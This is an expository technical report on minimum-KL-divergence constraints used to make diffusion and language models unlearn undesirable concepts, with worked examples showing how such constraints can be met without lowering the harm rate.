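# Minimum-divergence constraints against undesirable generative models, and how they can be met without reducing harm

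## Background: generative models, KL divergence and support

A generative model is an AI system that produces images, text or other data. A minimum-divergence constraint on its training requires its outputs, taken as a whole, to differ statistically by at least a set amount from those of a second model whose behaviour the developers want to avoid. Developers combine this constraint with an objective that keeps the trained model close to a pretrained one that already works well. For example, the pretrained model might draw good pictures of almost anything, while the undesirable model produces copyrighted or violent pictures. Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026) developed a general version of the method for image generators in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*.

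A model can satisfy the condition by occasionally producing an output the undesirable model never would, while still behaving badly almost as often as before. Explaining why requires a few definitions from probability and optimisation.

### Models as probability distributions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and it generates text by drawing one response at random according to those probabilities. After "The capital of France is", for example, nearly all the probability goes to responses that begin with "Paris". *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) defines a language model as a map from prompts to distributions over responses.

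Image models work the same way in a much larger space. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels is a list of 786,432 numbers, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. An image model spreads probability over this space, thickly around images that look like photographs or drawings and very thinly over static. Because the space is continuous, we use probability density (probability per unit of volume) instead of the probability of one exact picture. Developers start from a collection of examples and build a model whose new examples appear to come from the same underlying distribution, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes it.

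This report uses three distributions. The base model q is the pretrained model whose useful behaviour the developers want to keep. The undesirable model q_u represents the behaviour to avoid, and can be a separate system or the base model under a different prompt. The trained model p is the one the developers are choosing.

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives positive probability. For a language model this set is technically enormous, because the network's last layer, the softmax, gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability. Sampling rules that discard unlikely words shrink the set. A distribution p is absolutely continuous with respect to q, written p ≪ q, if p gives zero probability to any output to which q gives zero probability. This relation is not symmetric. For example, a model that draws only cats is absolutely continuous with respect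 to a model that draws cats and dogs, but not vice versa.

### KL divergence in two directions

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

The sum runs over all outputs x, and for images an integral replaces it. The divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from p, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output is under p than under q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Swapping p and q can change the value, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. With p as the trained model, D(p‖q) is the reverse KL and D(q‖p) is the forward KL.

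Take an image model that can draw only two things, a cat or a dog. The base model q draws a cat 90% of the time and a dog 10% of the time. The trained model p draws each half the time. Then

D(p‖q) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

D(q‖p) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

If the base model q never draws dogs, the second term of the reverse KL becomes 0.5 · ln(0.5/0), which is infinite, so the whole divergence is infinite. It would still be infinite if p drew only one dog in a million pictures, because any positive probability divided by zero makes the term infinite. The forward KL is only ln(1/0.5) ≈ 0.69 nats, because it averages over q's outputs, which include no dogs, and a term weighted by zero probability counts as zero by convention. If instead p draws only cats and q draws both, the forward KL is infinite and the reverse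 KL is finite.

The reverse KL is infinite when p gives positive probability to a set of outputs that q gives zero probability, and the forward KL is infinite when the roles of p and q are swapped. With finitely many possible outputs, each divergence is finite exactly when the corresponding absolute continuity condition holds. On continuous spaces, absolute continuity is necessary but not always sufficient. For example, if p is uniform between 0 and 1 and q has density proportional to exp(−1/x²) there, both cover the whole interval, but D(p‖q) is infinite because q's density falls too fast near zero. Khalafi and colleagues treat absolute continuity as sufficient, which is harmless for well-behaved densities.

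### Rewards, and what they cannot change

The most familiar use of the reverse KL is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of adapting a language model to people's preferences. Developers train a reward function r that scores outputs, then look for the model p that maximises

E_p[r] − β · D(p‖q)

where E_p[r] is the average reward of p's outputs and β > 0 sets the price of moving away from the base model. Raheja and Pochhi list several purposes for the second term. It keeps p near a model known to be capable, which makes it harder to exploit flaws in the reward function, and it preserves variety in the responses.

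This problem has an exact solution:

p*(x) = q(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a proof that needs no calculus. Substituting the definition of p* into the objective and rearranging yields

E_p[r] − β · D(p‖q) = β · log Z − β · D(p‖p*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on p. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when p = p*, so p* is the unique best choice. Dymetman traces the formula to work in control theory by Todorov and by Kappen in the 2000s, and says that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

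Taking logarithms makes the effect on the support plain:

log p*(x) = log q(x) + r(x)/β − log Z

The reward shifts each log-probability by a finite amount. An output with zero probability under q has a log-probability of minus infinity, so its probability stays at zero after any finite shift. An output with positive probability under q keeps a positive probability, however low its reward. So p* has the same support as q for any bounded reward. *DreOPD* (2026), a paper on training image generators, also notes this in a proof. KL-regularised training can make a behaviour very rare or very common, but the exact optimum neither adds a behaviour that the base model lacked nor removes one completely.

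In the cat-and-dog example, dogs get a reward of 1 and cats get 0. With β ≈ 0.46, the solution multiplies the weight on dogs by nine, which turns the 90/10 base model into the 50/50 one. If the base model never draws dogs, the solution never draws them either, whatever the value of β.

### Constraints, Lagrangians and multipliers

β is hard to choose because it is difficult to tell from its value what the resulting model will be like. Instead, one can state the requirement directly and let the procedure find the weight. *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning* (Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) formulates the reward problem as minimising D(p‖q) subject to E_p[r] ≥ b, where b is the lowest acceptable average reward.

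The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the objective with a weight λ ≥ 0, the multiplier:

L(p, λ) = D(p‖q) + λ · ( b − E_p[r] )

For a fixed λ, the p that minimises L is proportional to q · exp(λr), which is the earlier solution with λ in place of 1/β. The developers alternate between training the model against the current weighted sum and adjusting λ. They raise λ in proportion to how far the model falls short of the requirement, and lower it when the model exceeds the requirement, though never below zero. If the requirement is that at least half the pictures show dogs, λ converges to ln 9 ≈ 2.20, and the resulting model has a reverse KL of 0.51 nats from the base model, as in the worked example.

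This procedure relies on strong duality, which means that the constrained problem and its best weighted-sum version have the same optimal value. The weighted-sum value is found by minimising L over p for each λ and taking the largest of these minima. It never exceeds the true optimum, but in some problems it is lower, and then no weight leads to the right answer. The usual conditions for ruling out such a gap are convexity and the existence of at least one model that satisfies the constraints with strict inequality.

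### Upper limits and lower limits

A positive divergence constraint sets an upper limit on the divergence from a desirable model, such as D(p‖q) ≤ b. A negative constraint sets a lower limit on the divergence from an undesirable model, such as D(p‖q_u) ≥ b. The two behave very differently, even though they have the same form except for the direction of the inequality.

A set of models is convex if mixing any two members gives another member. Mixing two models means tossing a coin, possibly biased, to decide which one to sample from. KL divergence is convex in p, so the divergence of a mixture is at most the average of the two models' divergences, weighted by the coin's probabilities. If both models are within the upper limit, so is every mixture of them. The models that satisfy a positive constraint therefore form a convex set.

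Two models can each satisfy a lower limit on divergence while a mixture of them violates it. Suppose the model to avoid draws half cats and half dogs, and the lower limit is 0.3 nats. A model that draws 90% cats is 0.37 nats away, and so is a model that draws 90% dogs, so both are acceptable. An equal mixture of the two draws half cats and half dogs, which puts it at a divergence of zero from the model to avoid. The acceptable models form two separate groups, with the undesirable model between them. The same holds for forward KL, which is also convex in p. Ordinary convex theory therefore doesn't guarantee strong duality under negative constraints, and Khalafi and colleagues had to prove it another way.

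Reverse KL is infinite if p gives any probability to an output outside the reference model's support. An upper limit on reverse KL from a desirable model therefore keeps p inside that model's support. With a lower limit on reverse KL from an undesirable model, p can satisfy the constraint by giving any probability to an output outside that model's support.

### Diffusion models and the score

Most of the work on these constraints concerns diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. Training starts with a forward process that repeatedly adds a little Gaussian noise to a real image until only noise remains. At each noise level, the noised images have a distribution with density p_t. The score, ∇ log p_t(x), is the gradient of the log-density and gives the direction that increases it fastest from the noisy image x. A neural network learns to estimate the score at every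 noise level by minimising its squared error. To generate an image, the sampler starts with pure noise and takes many small steps guided by the estimated score, often adding a little fresh noise at each step. If the estimates are accurate, the generated images follow the distribution of the training data.

Scores also make KL divergences computable. Khalafi and colleagues (2025) show that, for two diffusion models with the same noise schedule, the reverse KL between their whole denoising paths is a weighted sum over the steps of the average squared difference between their scores. The divergence between the finished pictures alone is harder to compute, and their formula for it requires both networks to be the true scores of some noising process.

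### From upper limits to lower limits, 2024 to 2026

The constrained approach to diffusion models began with positive constraints. Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro (2024), in *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, wanted image generators that would not neglect groups with few training examples. They minimised the forward KL from the full data, D(q‖p), subject to upper limits D(qⁱ‖p) ≤ bᵢ for each under-represented group i. Because the problem is convex, strong duality holds, and the solution is a mixture of the full data and the groups, with the multipliers as weights:

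p* = ( q + Σ λᵢqⁱ ) / ( 1 + Σ λᵢ )

Tightening a group's limit raises that group's share of the model's output. When many of the 4s, 5s and 7s were removed from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the constrained model drew those digits more often than an unconstrained one did. Image quality also improved. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures statistical mismatch with reference images (lower is better), fell from 15.9 to 13.4. On Celeb-A, a collection of celebrity faces in which 42% of the pictures are labelled "male", it fell from 19.6 to 11.6. Another test took a model trained without any 9s and fine-tuned it on 9s alone. The model soon overfitted to the new digit when unconstrained, but with an upper limit on its divergence from the pretrained model, it learned to draw 9s and could still draw the other digits.

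The 2025 paper, published at the conference NeurIPS, uses reverse KL instead and addresses how to combine several pretrained models. The goal is to find the distribution p whose largest divergence from any of them is as small as possible. The solution is a weighted product of the models' distributions, again with weights from the multipliers. A product is zero wherever one factor is zero, so the combined model produces only what every component could produce. The paper compares this to a logical AND, and the mixtures that forward KL yields to a logical OR. They differ because reverse KL is infinite if p produces anything outside a component's support, while forward KL is infinite if p omits any part of that support. In one experiment, versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were fine-tuned on different rewards and then combined. Equal weights lowered some rewards by up to 30%, whereas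 the weights from the constrained problem improved all of them.

In the 2026 ICML paper, Khalafi and colleagues reversed the inequality to make a model unlearn concepts. In the reverse KL version, the trained model minimises D(p‖q) subject to D(p‖q_u) ≥ b, with one such constraint for each concept to remove. An infinite divergence satisfies this constraint, although it would have violated the upper limits in the earlier papers. They exclude that case by considering only models that are absolutely continuous with respect to both q and q_u.

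## Why a large divergence from a bad model need not mean less harm

With one behaviour to remove, the developers look for the model p that solves

minimise D(p‖q) subject to D(p‖q_u) ≥ b

Here q is the base model, q_u is the undesirable model and b is the required divergence in nats. The developers care about the harm rate, the probability that an output of p falls in the set of harmful outputs. The problem doesn't include the harm rate and uses the constraint as a proxy, on the assumption that a model far from q_u will seldom do what q_u does. That assumption can fail in several ways, and in the most extreme case the constraint has no effect.

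### When the constraint changes nothing

Suppose the base model q sometimes produces an output that the undesirable model q_u never produces. For example, q may be a general image generator that draws teapots and bridges as well as violent scenes, while q_u draws only violent scenes. Then D(q‖q_u) is infinite, so q meets the constraint for every value of b. Since q is also the only model with zero divergence from q, the unique solution is p = q, and training returns the base model with its harm rate unchanged.

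A model can meet the constraint by generating just one teapot in a billion pictures, if teapots are outside the support of q_u. More generally, the solution is p = q whenever D(q‖q_u) ≥ b, so a base model that is already far enough from q_u stays unchanged, however much harm it does.

If q's support instead lies inside q_u's, the objective prevents p from placing mass outside q_u's support, because any p with a finite D(p‖q) stays within q's support. In symbols, p ≪ q and q ≪ q_u imply p ≪ q_u.

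With finitely many possible outputs, D(p‖q_u) is then finite too. It is at most ln(1/m), where m is the smallest probability that q_u gives to any output in q's support. On continuous spaces, absolute continuity doesn't guarantee a finite divergence.

The protection depends on using reverse KL in the objective. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) points out that forward KL, D(q‖p), imposes only a finite penalty when p places probability outside q's support. Moving 1% of p's probability there adds about 0.01 nats to the divergence.

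Developers can easily end up in the unprotected case by representing the bad behaviour with a finite collection of examples, because q_u then gives zero probability to everything else. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a trained model is very likely to give positive probability to points outside the support of the data. The model's reverse KL from q_u is then infinite, even if developers trained it on exactly those examples.

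### A model with three possible outputs

A small example shows how the constraint goes from useful to useless as q_u changes slightly. A model can produce a safe and useful output, a harmful output, or junk, meaning something harmless but worthless such as a page of random characters. The base model is q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), so its harm rate is 40%. The limit is b = 1 nat. Consider three undesirable models that differ almost only in how often they produce junk:

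| q_u (safe, harmful, junk) | D(q‖q_u) in nats | Solution p | Harm rate of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.10, 0.89, 0.01) | 0.72 | (0.57, 0.30, 0.13) | 30% |
| (0.10, 0.8999, 0.0001) | 1.17 | (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | 40% |
| (0.10, 0.90, 0) | infinite | (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | 40% |

When q_u produces junk 1% of the time, the base model's divergence from it is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.10) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.89) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ 0.80 − 0.32 + 0.23 ≈ 0.72

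This total is below the limit, so the model has to change, and the harm rate drops by a quarter. If q_u produces junk only once in 10,000 outputs, the last term grows from 0.23 to 0.69 and the total exceeds one nat, so the base model satisfies the constraint without changing. This undesirable model is slightly more harmful than the one with 1% junk, yet training against it leaves more harm. If q_u never produces junk, the base model satisfies the constraint at any limit.

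Even where the constraint binds, part of the change has nothing to do with safety. Splitting the logarithm shows why:

D(p‖q_u) = D(p‖q) + E_p[ log( q(x)/q_u(x) ) ]

For a given divergence from the base model, p diverges most from q_u when it gives more probability to outputs with a high ratio of q to q_u. If 1% of q_u's outputs are junk, that ratio is 10 for junk, 5 for safe outputs and 0.45 for harmful ones. The solution therefore raises the probability of junk by 29% and that of safe outputs by only 14%.

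A stricter limit makes the imbalance worse. If the undesirable model produces junk once in 10,000 outputs, raising b to 2 nats gives a solution of about (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). The harm rate falls to 30%, but almost all the probability removed from the harmful output goes to junk. The junk rate doubles, and the safe share barely changes.

A high minimum divergence b can exclude even the best model. Suppose q_u produces safe, harmful and junk outputs with probabilities 0.10, 0.89 and 0.01. A model that always gives the safe output is then ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats from q_u, and a model that always gives junk is ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats away. If b is 2.5 nats, the perfectly safe model fails the constraint, while a model that produces 30% harmful outputs and 70% junk passes, at 2.65 nats.

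The sensitivity that causes these problems is useful for merging pretrained models, as De Santi, Franke and colleagues note in *A Unified Density Operator View of Flow Control and Merging* (2026), because reverse KL heavily penalises a merged model for putting probability where one of the pretrained models has little. But when the constraint is a lower limit on divergence from q_u, any output that q_u rarely produces helps p meet the limit, whether that output is good or worthless.

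### Adding a reward

One might hope that a reward would force the model to change and so bring the constraint back into play. The problem becomes

maximise E_p[r] − β · D(p‖q) subject to D(p‖q_u) ≥ b

Without the constraint, the solution is proportional to q · exp(r/β), and for any bounded reward it has the same support as q. If q gives probability to outputs outside q_u's support, so does this solution, and its divergence from q_u is infinite. It then satisfies the constraint for every b, so adding the constraint doesn't change the solution, and any change in the harm rate comes from the reward alone. If q's support lies inside q_u's, the reward can't make the divergence infinite in this way, because the solution stays within q's support.

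In the three-output example with q_u = (0.10, 0.90, 0) and β = 1, suppose the reward model mistakenly gives harmful outputs a reward of 1 and all other outputs a reward of 0. The harm rate rises from 40% to 64%, and the constraint doesn't prevent this at any value of b. If the reward model instead gives harmful outputs a reward of −1, the harm rate falls to 20%, as it would without the constraint.

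Penalising junk also doesn't stop a model from meeting the constraint without reducing harm. A reward of −10 for junk cuts its probability from 10% to about five in a million, but the divergence stays infinite as long as that probability is positive.

The penalty does help when q_u occasionally produces junk. With q_u = (0.10, 0.8999, 0.0001), the penalised model without the constraint is about (0.556, 0.444, 0.000005). This is only 0.64 nats from q_u, so the one-nat limit binds again, and the constrained solution has a harm rate of about 31%. Developers could use such a reward if they knew which worthless outputs to penalise, but a real model produces many kinds.

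### Models that give every output some probability

Between two language models with softmax outputs, the divergence over strings of limited length is never infinite. The flaw survives in finite form. Let q_u be a model whose ordinary outputs are all harmful, and let s be a harmless string to which q_u gives probability e⁻⁵⁰⁰. Let p copy q_u 99% of the time and produce s the other 1%. Then

D(p‖q_u) ≈ 0.99 · ln 0.99 + 0.01 · ln( 0.01/e⁻⁵⁰⁰ ) ≈ −0.01 + 4.95 ≈ 4.9 nats

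This model meets any minimum divergence up to 4.9 nats with a harm rate of 99%. Long texts easily reach probabilities as small as e⁻⁵⁰⁰. If q_u gives each of a hundred successive words a probability of about 0.7%, or e⁻⁵, the whole passage has probability e⁻⁵⁰⁰. With longer strings, the model's behaviour can change even less. If p produces a string once in a thousand outputs, the divergence reaches one nat when q_u gives that string a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁸, which takes roughly two hundred words at e⁻⁵ per word.

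*A Note on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions* (2026) explains that KL divergence compares whole probability distributions, and that its value can depend heavily on categories that are very unlikely under one distribution but not negligible under the other.

The objective limits which strings can serve this purpose. If s were just as unlikely under the base model, producing it 1% of the time would also add about 4.9 nats to D(p‖q), so the minimisation would avoid it. The useful strings are those that q produces readily and q_u almost never produces. Suppose 1% of the base model's output is harmless text such as cooking recipes, and q_u gives all such text a combined probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰. The base model is then already at least 4.9 nats from q_u, and it meets any limit below that without training.

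The total variation distance between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outputs. The harmful outputs are one such set, so two models at a small total variation distance have nearly the same harm rate. Sason and Verdú (2015) observe in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence* that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation and still have an arbitrarily high KL divergence. A model can therefore meet any minimum KL divergence from the undesirable model and still have almost exactly the same harm rate.

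Sason and Verdú also prove a bound that holds when there are finitely many outputs and q_u gives each of them at least some probability m > 0. If δ is the total variation distance between p and q_u, then

D(p‖q_u) ≤ ln( 1 + 2δ²/m )

Under these conditions, a lower limit on divergence forces p to differ from q_u by some minimum amount. With b = 1 nat and m = 0.01, δ must be at least 0.093, or about nine percentage points of probability. With m = 0.0001 the minimum is less than one percentage point, and with m = e⁻⁵⁰⁰ it is around e⁻²⁵⁰, which is negligible. *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L_1 balls* (2012) notes that a similar estimate becomes vacuous when the reference distribution has infinite support. Even a large δ shows only that p differs from q_u somewhere, not necessarily in its harmful outputs.

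Image models reach large divergences even more easily. *ReFORM* (2026), a paper on learning from recorded behaviour, gives the example of two bell curves with variance 1 whose centres are μ apart. Both give positive density to every number, but their KL divergence is μ²/2, which exceeds any limit if μ is large enough. In many dimensions the shift can be tiny. Take an undesirable model that draws one harmful picture and adds a little independent Gaussian noise to each of its 786,432 numbers. Let p draw the same picture with the same amount of noise, but brighten every number by one hundredth of the noise's standard deviation. The divergence is

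786,432 · 0.01² / 2 ≈ 39 nats

Nobody could see the difference between the two models' pictures, and both models are harmful every time.

Without noise, the divergence can be infinite. According to the survey *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), the usual KL formula breaks down when images lie on a surface of much lower dimension than the space of all pixel values. If p and q_u draw from two different such surfaces, p can give positive probability to a region where q_u gives none, no matter how close the surfaces are. The divergence between two image models may then be infinite just because one renders the same scenes in slightly different colours.

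### Concentrating on a single harmful output

So far p has gained divergence by producing something that q_u rarely or never does. A model can also gain it by producing only things that q_u does. Let q_u draw one of 1,000 harmful images, each with probability 1/1,000, and let p always draw the same one of them. Then

D(p‖q_u) = 1 · ln( 1/(1/1,000) ) = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats

Both models have a harm rate of 100%, but their outputs differ in variety. For a uniform q_u over N outputs, the divergence equals ln N − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of p, a measure of how widely p spreads its probability. The divergence therefore grows as p's outputs become less varied.

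Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, identified this problem in reinforcement learning, where they had a different purpose for lower limits. They wanted an agent to find several distinct ways to win a game, so they trained one strategy after another and required each to differ from all earlier ones by at least a threshold δ. KL divergence was the natural measure of difference, but they rejected it after writing it as

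D(p‖q_u) = −E_p[ log q_u ] − H(p)

where q_u stands for an earlier strategy. The first part is the cross-entropy, which is large when p does things that are unlikely under q_u. Subtracting the entropy means that p can also increase the divergence by becoming more repetitive, which is usually undesirable in reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only the cross-entropy.

In the example with 1,000 images, using cross-entropy removes any credit for repetition. Every model that draws only from those images has a cross-entropy of 6.9 nats, whether it draws one of them or all of them, so a required minimum above 6.9 excludes them all. But because cross-entropy is an average, one extremely unlikely output can still raise it above any minimum. Their final method instead checks each sampled course of play separately. Only those that are sufficiently unlikely under all the earlier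 strategies count towards the game's reward, so one strange course of play can't make up for many familiar ones.

In the constrained unlearning problem, the objective penalizes repetition. If the base model q spreads its 40% of harmful outputs evenly over the same 1,000 images, a model that always produces a single one of them has a divergence of ln 2,500 ≈ 7.8 nats from q. The exact solution avoids this repetition because every harmful image has the same ratio of q to q_u, so the solution keeps them in equal proportion. The example therefore shows that meeting the lower limit is no evidence that a model is safe, but it doesn't predict what training will do.

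Repetition becomes a real danger if the weight on the undesirable model is too high. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) presents a method for training agents from good and bad demonstrations. It minimises the divergence from good behaviour minus α times the divergence from bad behaviour, and the paper notes that this objective is convex when α < 1. Expanding the logarithms shows what changes above 1. With q as the good model and q_u as the bad one,

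D(p‖q) − α · D(p‖q_u) = −(1 − α) · H(p) − E_p[ log q ] + α · E_p[ log q_u ]

The objective favours variety when α is below 1 and penalises it when α is above 1. In the latter case, with finitely many outputs, a model that always produces the output with the highest value of q/q_u^α achieves the minimum. For q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), q_u = (0.10, 0.89, 0.01) and α = 2, that is the third output, which is junk, so the model would be harmless but useless.

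### Why no lower limit caps the harm rate

The data-processing inequality explains all the failures so far. Under this inequality, grouping outputs into categories can't increase the divergence between two models. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) gives the intuition that coarser observations can't make two distributions easier to tell apart.

Sort all outputs into harmful and harmless. Write h for the harm rate of p and h_u for that of q_u. Then

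D(p‖q_u) ≥ d(h‖h_u), where d(h‖h_u) = h · ln(h/h_u) + (1 − h) · ln( (1 − h)/(1 − h_u) )

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses this two-category form to study mathematical reasoning. The categories are correct and incorrect solutions, and it compares a model's success rate before and after selecting the best of many attempts. The inequality gives the minimum distance the new distribution must have moved to reach its higher success rate.

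The same reasoning applies to harm. If the undesirable model has a harm rate of 90%, any model with a harm rate of 1% diverges from it by at least 2.2 nats. A low harm rate therefore requires a large divergence, which is presumably why the constraint seems sensible.

But developers who impose D(p‖q_u) ≥ b need the converse, that a large divergence implies a low harm rate. The inequality and the constraint both give only lower bounds on the divergence, so together they don't give an upper bound on the harm rate h. An upper bound on the divergence from a safe model, by contrast, would limit how far the harm rate could rise above that model's.

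An exact version of the inequality shows where the rest of the divergence comes from:

D(p‖q_u) = d(h‖h_u) + h · D_harmful + (1 − h) · D_harmless

D_harmful compares only the two models' harmful outputs, with each model's probabilities for those outputs rescaled to sum to one. D_harmless does the same for harmless outputs. Neither depends on how often p produces harmful outputs.

In the three-output example, when the undesirable model q_u produces junk 1% of the time, the base model's divergence from it is 0.72 nats, of which 0.70 comes from the difference in harm rates and 0.02 from the mix of safe outputs and junk. When q_u produces junk once in 10,000 outputs, the divergence is 1.17 nats, with 0.75 from the harm rates and 0.42 from the mix. The base model then meets the one-nat minimum only because of the mix. When p repeats one of 1,000 harmful images, the harm rates contribute nothing,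 and all 6.9 nats come from D_harmful.

The decomposition also shows how p can meet any limit b at almost any harm rate h. It can put the remaining probability, 1 − h, on a single harmless output whose share of q_u's harmless outputs is at most e^(−b/(1−h)). For b = 5 nats and a harm rate of 99%, that share is e⁻⁵⁰⁰. If q_u has outputs this rare, or if p can produce an output that q_u never produces, the constraint alone permits every harm rate below 100%.

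Constraining only d(h‖h_u) would stop irrelevant differences from counting, but it still wouldn't be safe, because a model can diverge from q_u by being more harmful as well as by being less harmful. If q_u is harmful half the time, d(h‖h_u) is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats both for a model that is always harmful and for one that is never harmful.

### Earlier statements of the flaw

Parts of this argument appeared before the 2026 paper by Khalafi and colleagues. In *Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), Li, Hsu and colleagues studied models that reconstruct a picture from part of it. They wanted good reconstructions of the pictures to be retained, and reconstructions of the "forget" pictures that differed as much as possible from the originals. Their initial objective subtracted α times the forward KL, D(forget pictures‖model), and they noticed that this objective has no lower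 bound.

Li and colleagues prove in an appendix that infinitely many distributions are at an infinite KL divergence from any given one. For continuous distributions, the proof removes a region and rescales the rest. For example, a model that omits 1% of the forget distribution and reproduces the other 99% already has an infinite forward KL divergence from it. This is the forward-KL counterpart of escape outside the support. Li and colleagues concluded that infinite losses would make training unstable, but didn't discuss how much of the forgotten material such a model would still produce.

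To keep the loss finite, they proposed considering only outputs with the same mean and covariance as the forget pictures, and stated that Gaussian noise then gives the largest possible divergence. This can't be right in general. If the forget distribution were itself Gaussian, the noise would match it exactly and the divergence would be zero, while any other distribution with the same mean and covariance would have a larger one. Their practical method doesn't depend on this claim. It trains the model to treat forget pictures as noise, and the resulting reconstructions are nearly noise.

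Khalafi and colleagues come close to stating the reverse-KL version in their proof. In an appendix, they note that their construction breaks down if p isn't absolutely continuous with respect to q or q_u, and they call this "an infeasible case" of the problem. The constraint allows this case for q_u, but they exclude it by separately assuming that p ≪ q_u.

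## Reverse KL constraints: the solution, the training procedure and the tests

With that case excluded, the problem has an explicit solution. Khalafi and colleagues label the problem RU and allow for m undesirable models, one for each concept to remove:

minimise D(p‖q) subject to D(p‖q_u,i) ≥ b_i for i = 1, …, m

In the image experiments, the base model q is a text-to-image generator with a general prompt, such as "a photo of a dog". Each q_u,i is the same generator with a prompt for something unwanted, such as a particular breed.

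### Deriving the solution

The Lagrangian has one multiplier for each constraint:

L(p, λ) = D(p‖q) + Σ λ_i · ( b_i − D(p‖q_u,i) )

Every divergence in this expression contains the term E_p[log p]. The objective contributes it once with a plus sign, and the constraints contribute it Λ times with a minus sign, where Λ = Σ λ_i is the sum of the multipliers. Collecting terms gives

L(p, λ) = Σ λ_i b_i + (1 − Λ) · E_p[log p] − E_p[ log q − Σ λ_i log q_u,i ]

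If Λ is below 1, the last two terms combine into a single divergence:

L(p, λ) = Σ λ_i b_i + (1 − Λ) · ( D(p‖p_λ) − log Z )

where p_λ(x) = (1/Z) · q(x)^(1/(1−Λ)) / ∏ q_u,i(x)^(λ_i/(1−Λ))

Z is again the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Only D(p‖p_λ) depends on p, and it is zero when p = p_λ, so p_λ is the unique best model for these multipliers. With a single undesirable model, the formula is easier to read in this form:

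p_λ ∝ q · (q/q_u)^(λ/(1−λ))

The solution is the base model with each output reweighted by the ratio of its probability under q to its probability under q_u, raised to a power that depends on λ. The power is 1 when λ = 0.5 and 9 when λ = 0.9, so the reweighting becomes extreme as λ approaches 1.

At Λ = 1 the E_p[log p] terms cancel, so the Lagrangian is linear in p. Its minimizer puts all the probability on the output with the highest ratio of q to the weighted product of the undesirable models. Khalafi and colleagues call this case degenerate and suggest scaling the multipliers down to avoid it. With one constraint, this means accepting a smaller divergence from q_u.

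When Λ is above 1, the factor 1 − Λ is negative, so minimising the Lagrangian means making p's divergence from p_λ as large as possible. That divergence has no upper bound, so the Lagrangian has no minimum. The paper shows this using distributions outside the shared support, whose divergence is infinite, but its duality proof excludes those distributions. The conclusion holds without them, because on a continuous space the divergence also grows without limit as p concentrates on an ever smaller region.

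### Strong duality without convexity

The formula gives the best model for fixed multipliers. It solves the constrained problem only if some choice of multipliers yields that problem's solution. Convexity doesn't guarantee that such a choice exists, because the models that satisfy a lower limit on divergence don't form a convex set. Khalafi and colleagues address this by combining models in a different way.

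One can patch the two models together instead of tossing a coin to decide which to sample from. This means dividing the space of images into two regions and using the first model's density in one and the second model's density in the other. On a continuous space, Lyapunov's convexity theorem guarantees that for any finite list of integrals, some division splits every one in exactly the desired proportion. With one constraint and two models, the list has six entries: each model's total probability, its contribution to the objective and its contribution to the constraint. The patched model then has a total probability of one, and its divergences from q and q_u are exactly the weighted averages of the two original models' divergences.

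The two acceptable models from the background section, which draw 90% cats and 90% dogs, show the difference. An equal mixture of them matches the model to avoid. The patched model instead uses the first model's density on half of the cat pictures and half of the dog pictures, and the second model's density on the rest. It still draws cats and dogs equally often, but within each kind it draws one half of the pictures nine times as often as the other, and its divergence from the model to avoid stays at 0.37 nats.

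The set of achievable values for the objective and constraints is therefore convex, even though the set of acceptable models is not. A flat surface touches this set at the optimum, and its slopes are the multipliers. The argument requires at least one model that exceeds every limit. It also requires all the integrals to be finite, because Lyapunov's theorem can't be used to divide an infinite quantity in proportion. The proof uses absolute continuity at this step.

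The patched model also shows that duality has little to do with behaviour. It keeps its full distance from the model to avoid by assigning higher probability to some cat pictures than to other, equally ordinary ones.

A shorter argument covers many cases. Suppose some λ with Λ below 1 gives a model p_λ that meets all the limits, and meets them with equality wherever the multiplier is positive. Any other model p′ that meets the limits then satisfies

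D(p′‖q) ≥ L(p′, λ) ≥ L(p_λ, λ) = D(p_λ‖q)

so p_λ is optimal. This also works for language models, to which Lyapunov's theorem doesn't apply because a single string can't be divided into smaller pieces.

### What the support assumption excludes

Khalafi and colleagues formally assume that at least one bounded model p satisfies p ≪ q and p ≪ q_u,i for every i. Their proof restricts the search to such models. To derive the solution, they also assume that q and all the q_u,i have the same support.

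The objective already rules out models that place probability outside q's support. Models that place probability outside q_u's support satisfy the inequality as written, and only this assumption excludes them.

Excluding them sometimes helps. In the three-output example, take q_u = (0.10, 0.90, 0) for safe, harmful and junk outputs, with a limit of 1 nat. Without the exclusion, the solution is the base model, with a harm rate of 40%. With the exclusion, p cannot produce junk, so the constraint binds. The solution is then about (0.69, 0.31, 0), which lowers the harm rate to 31%.

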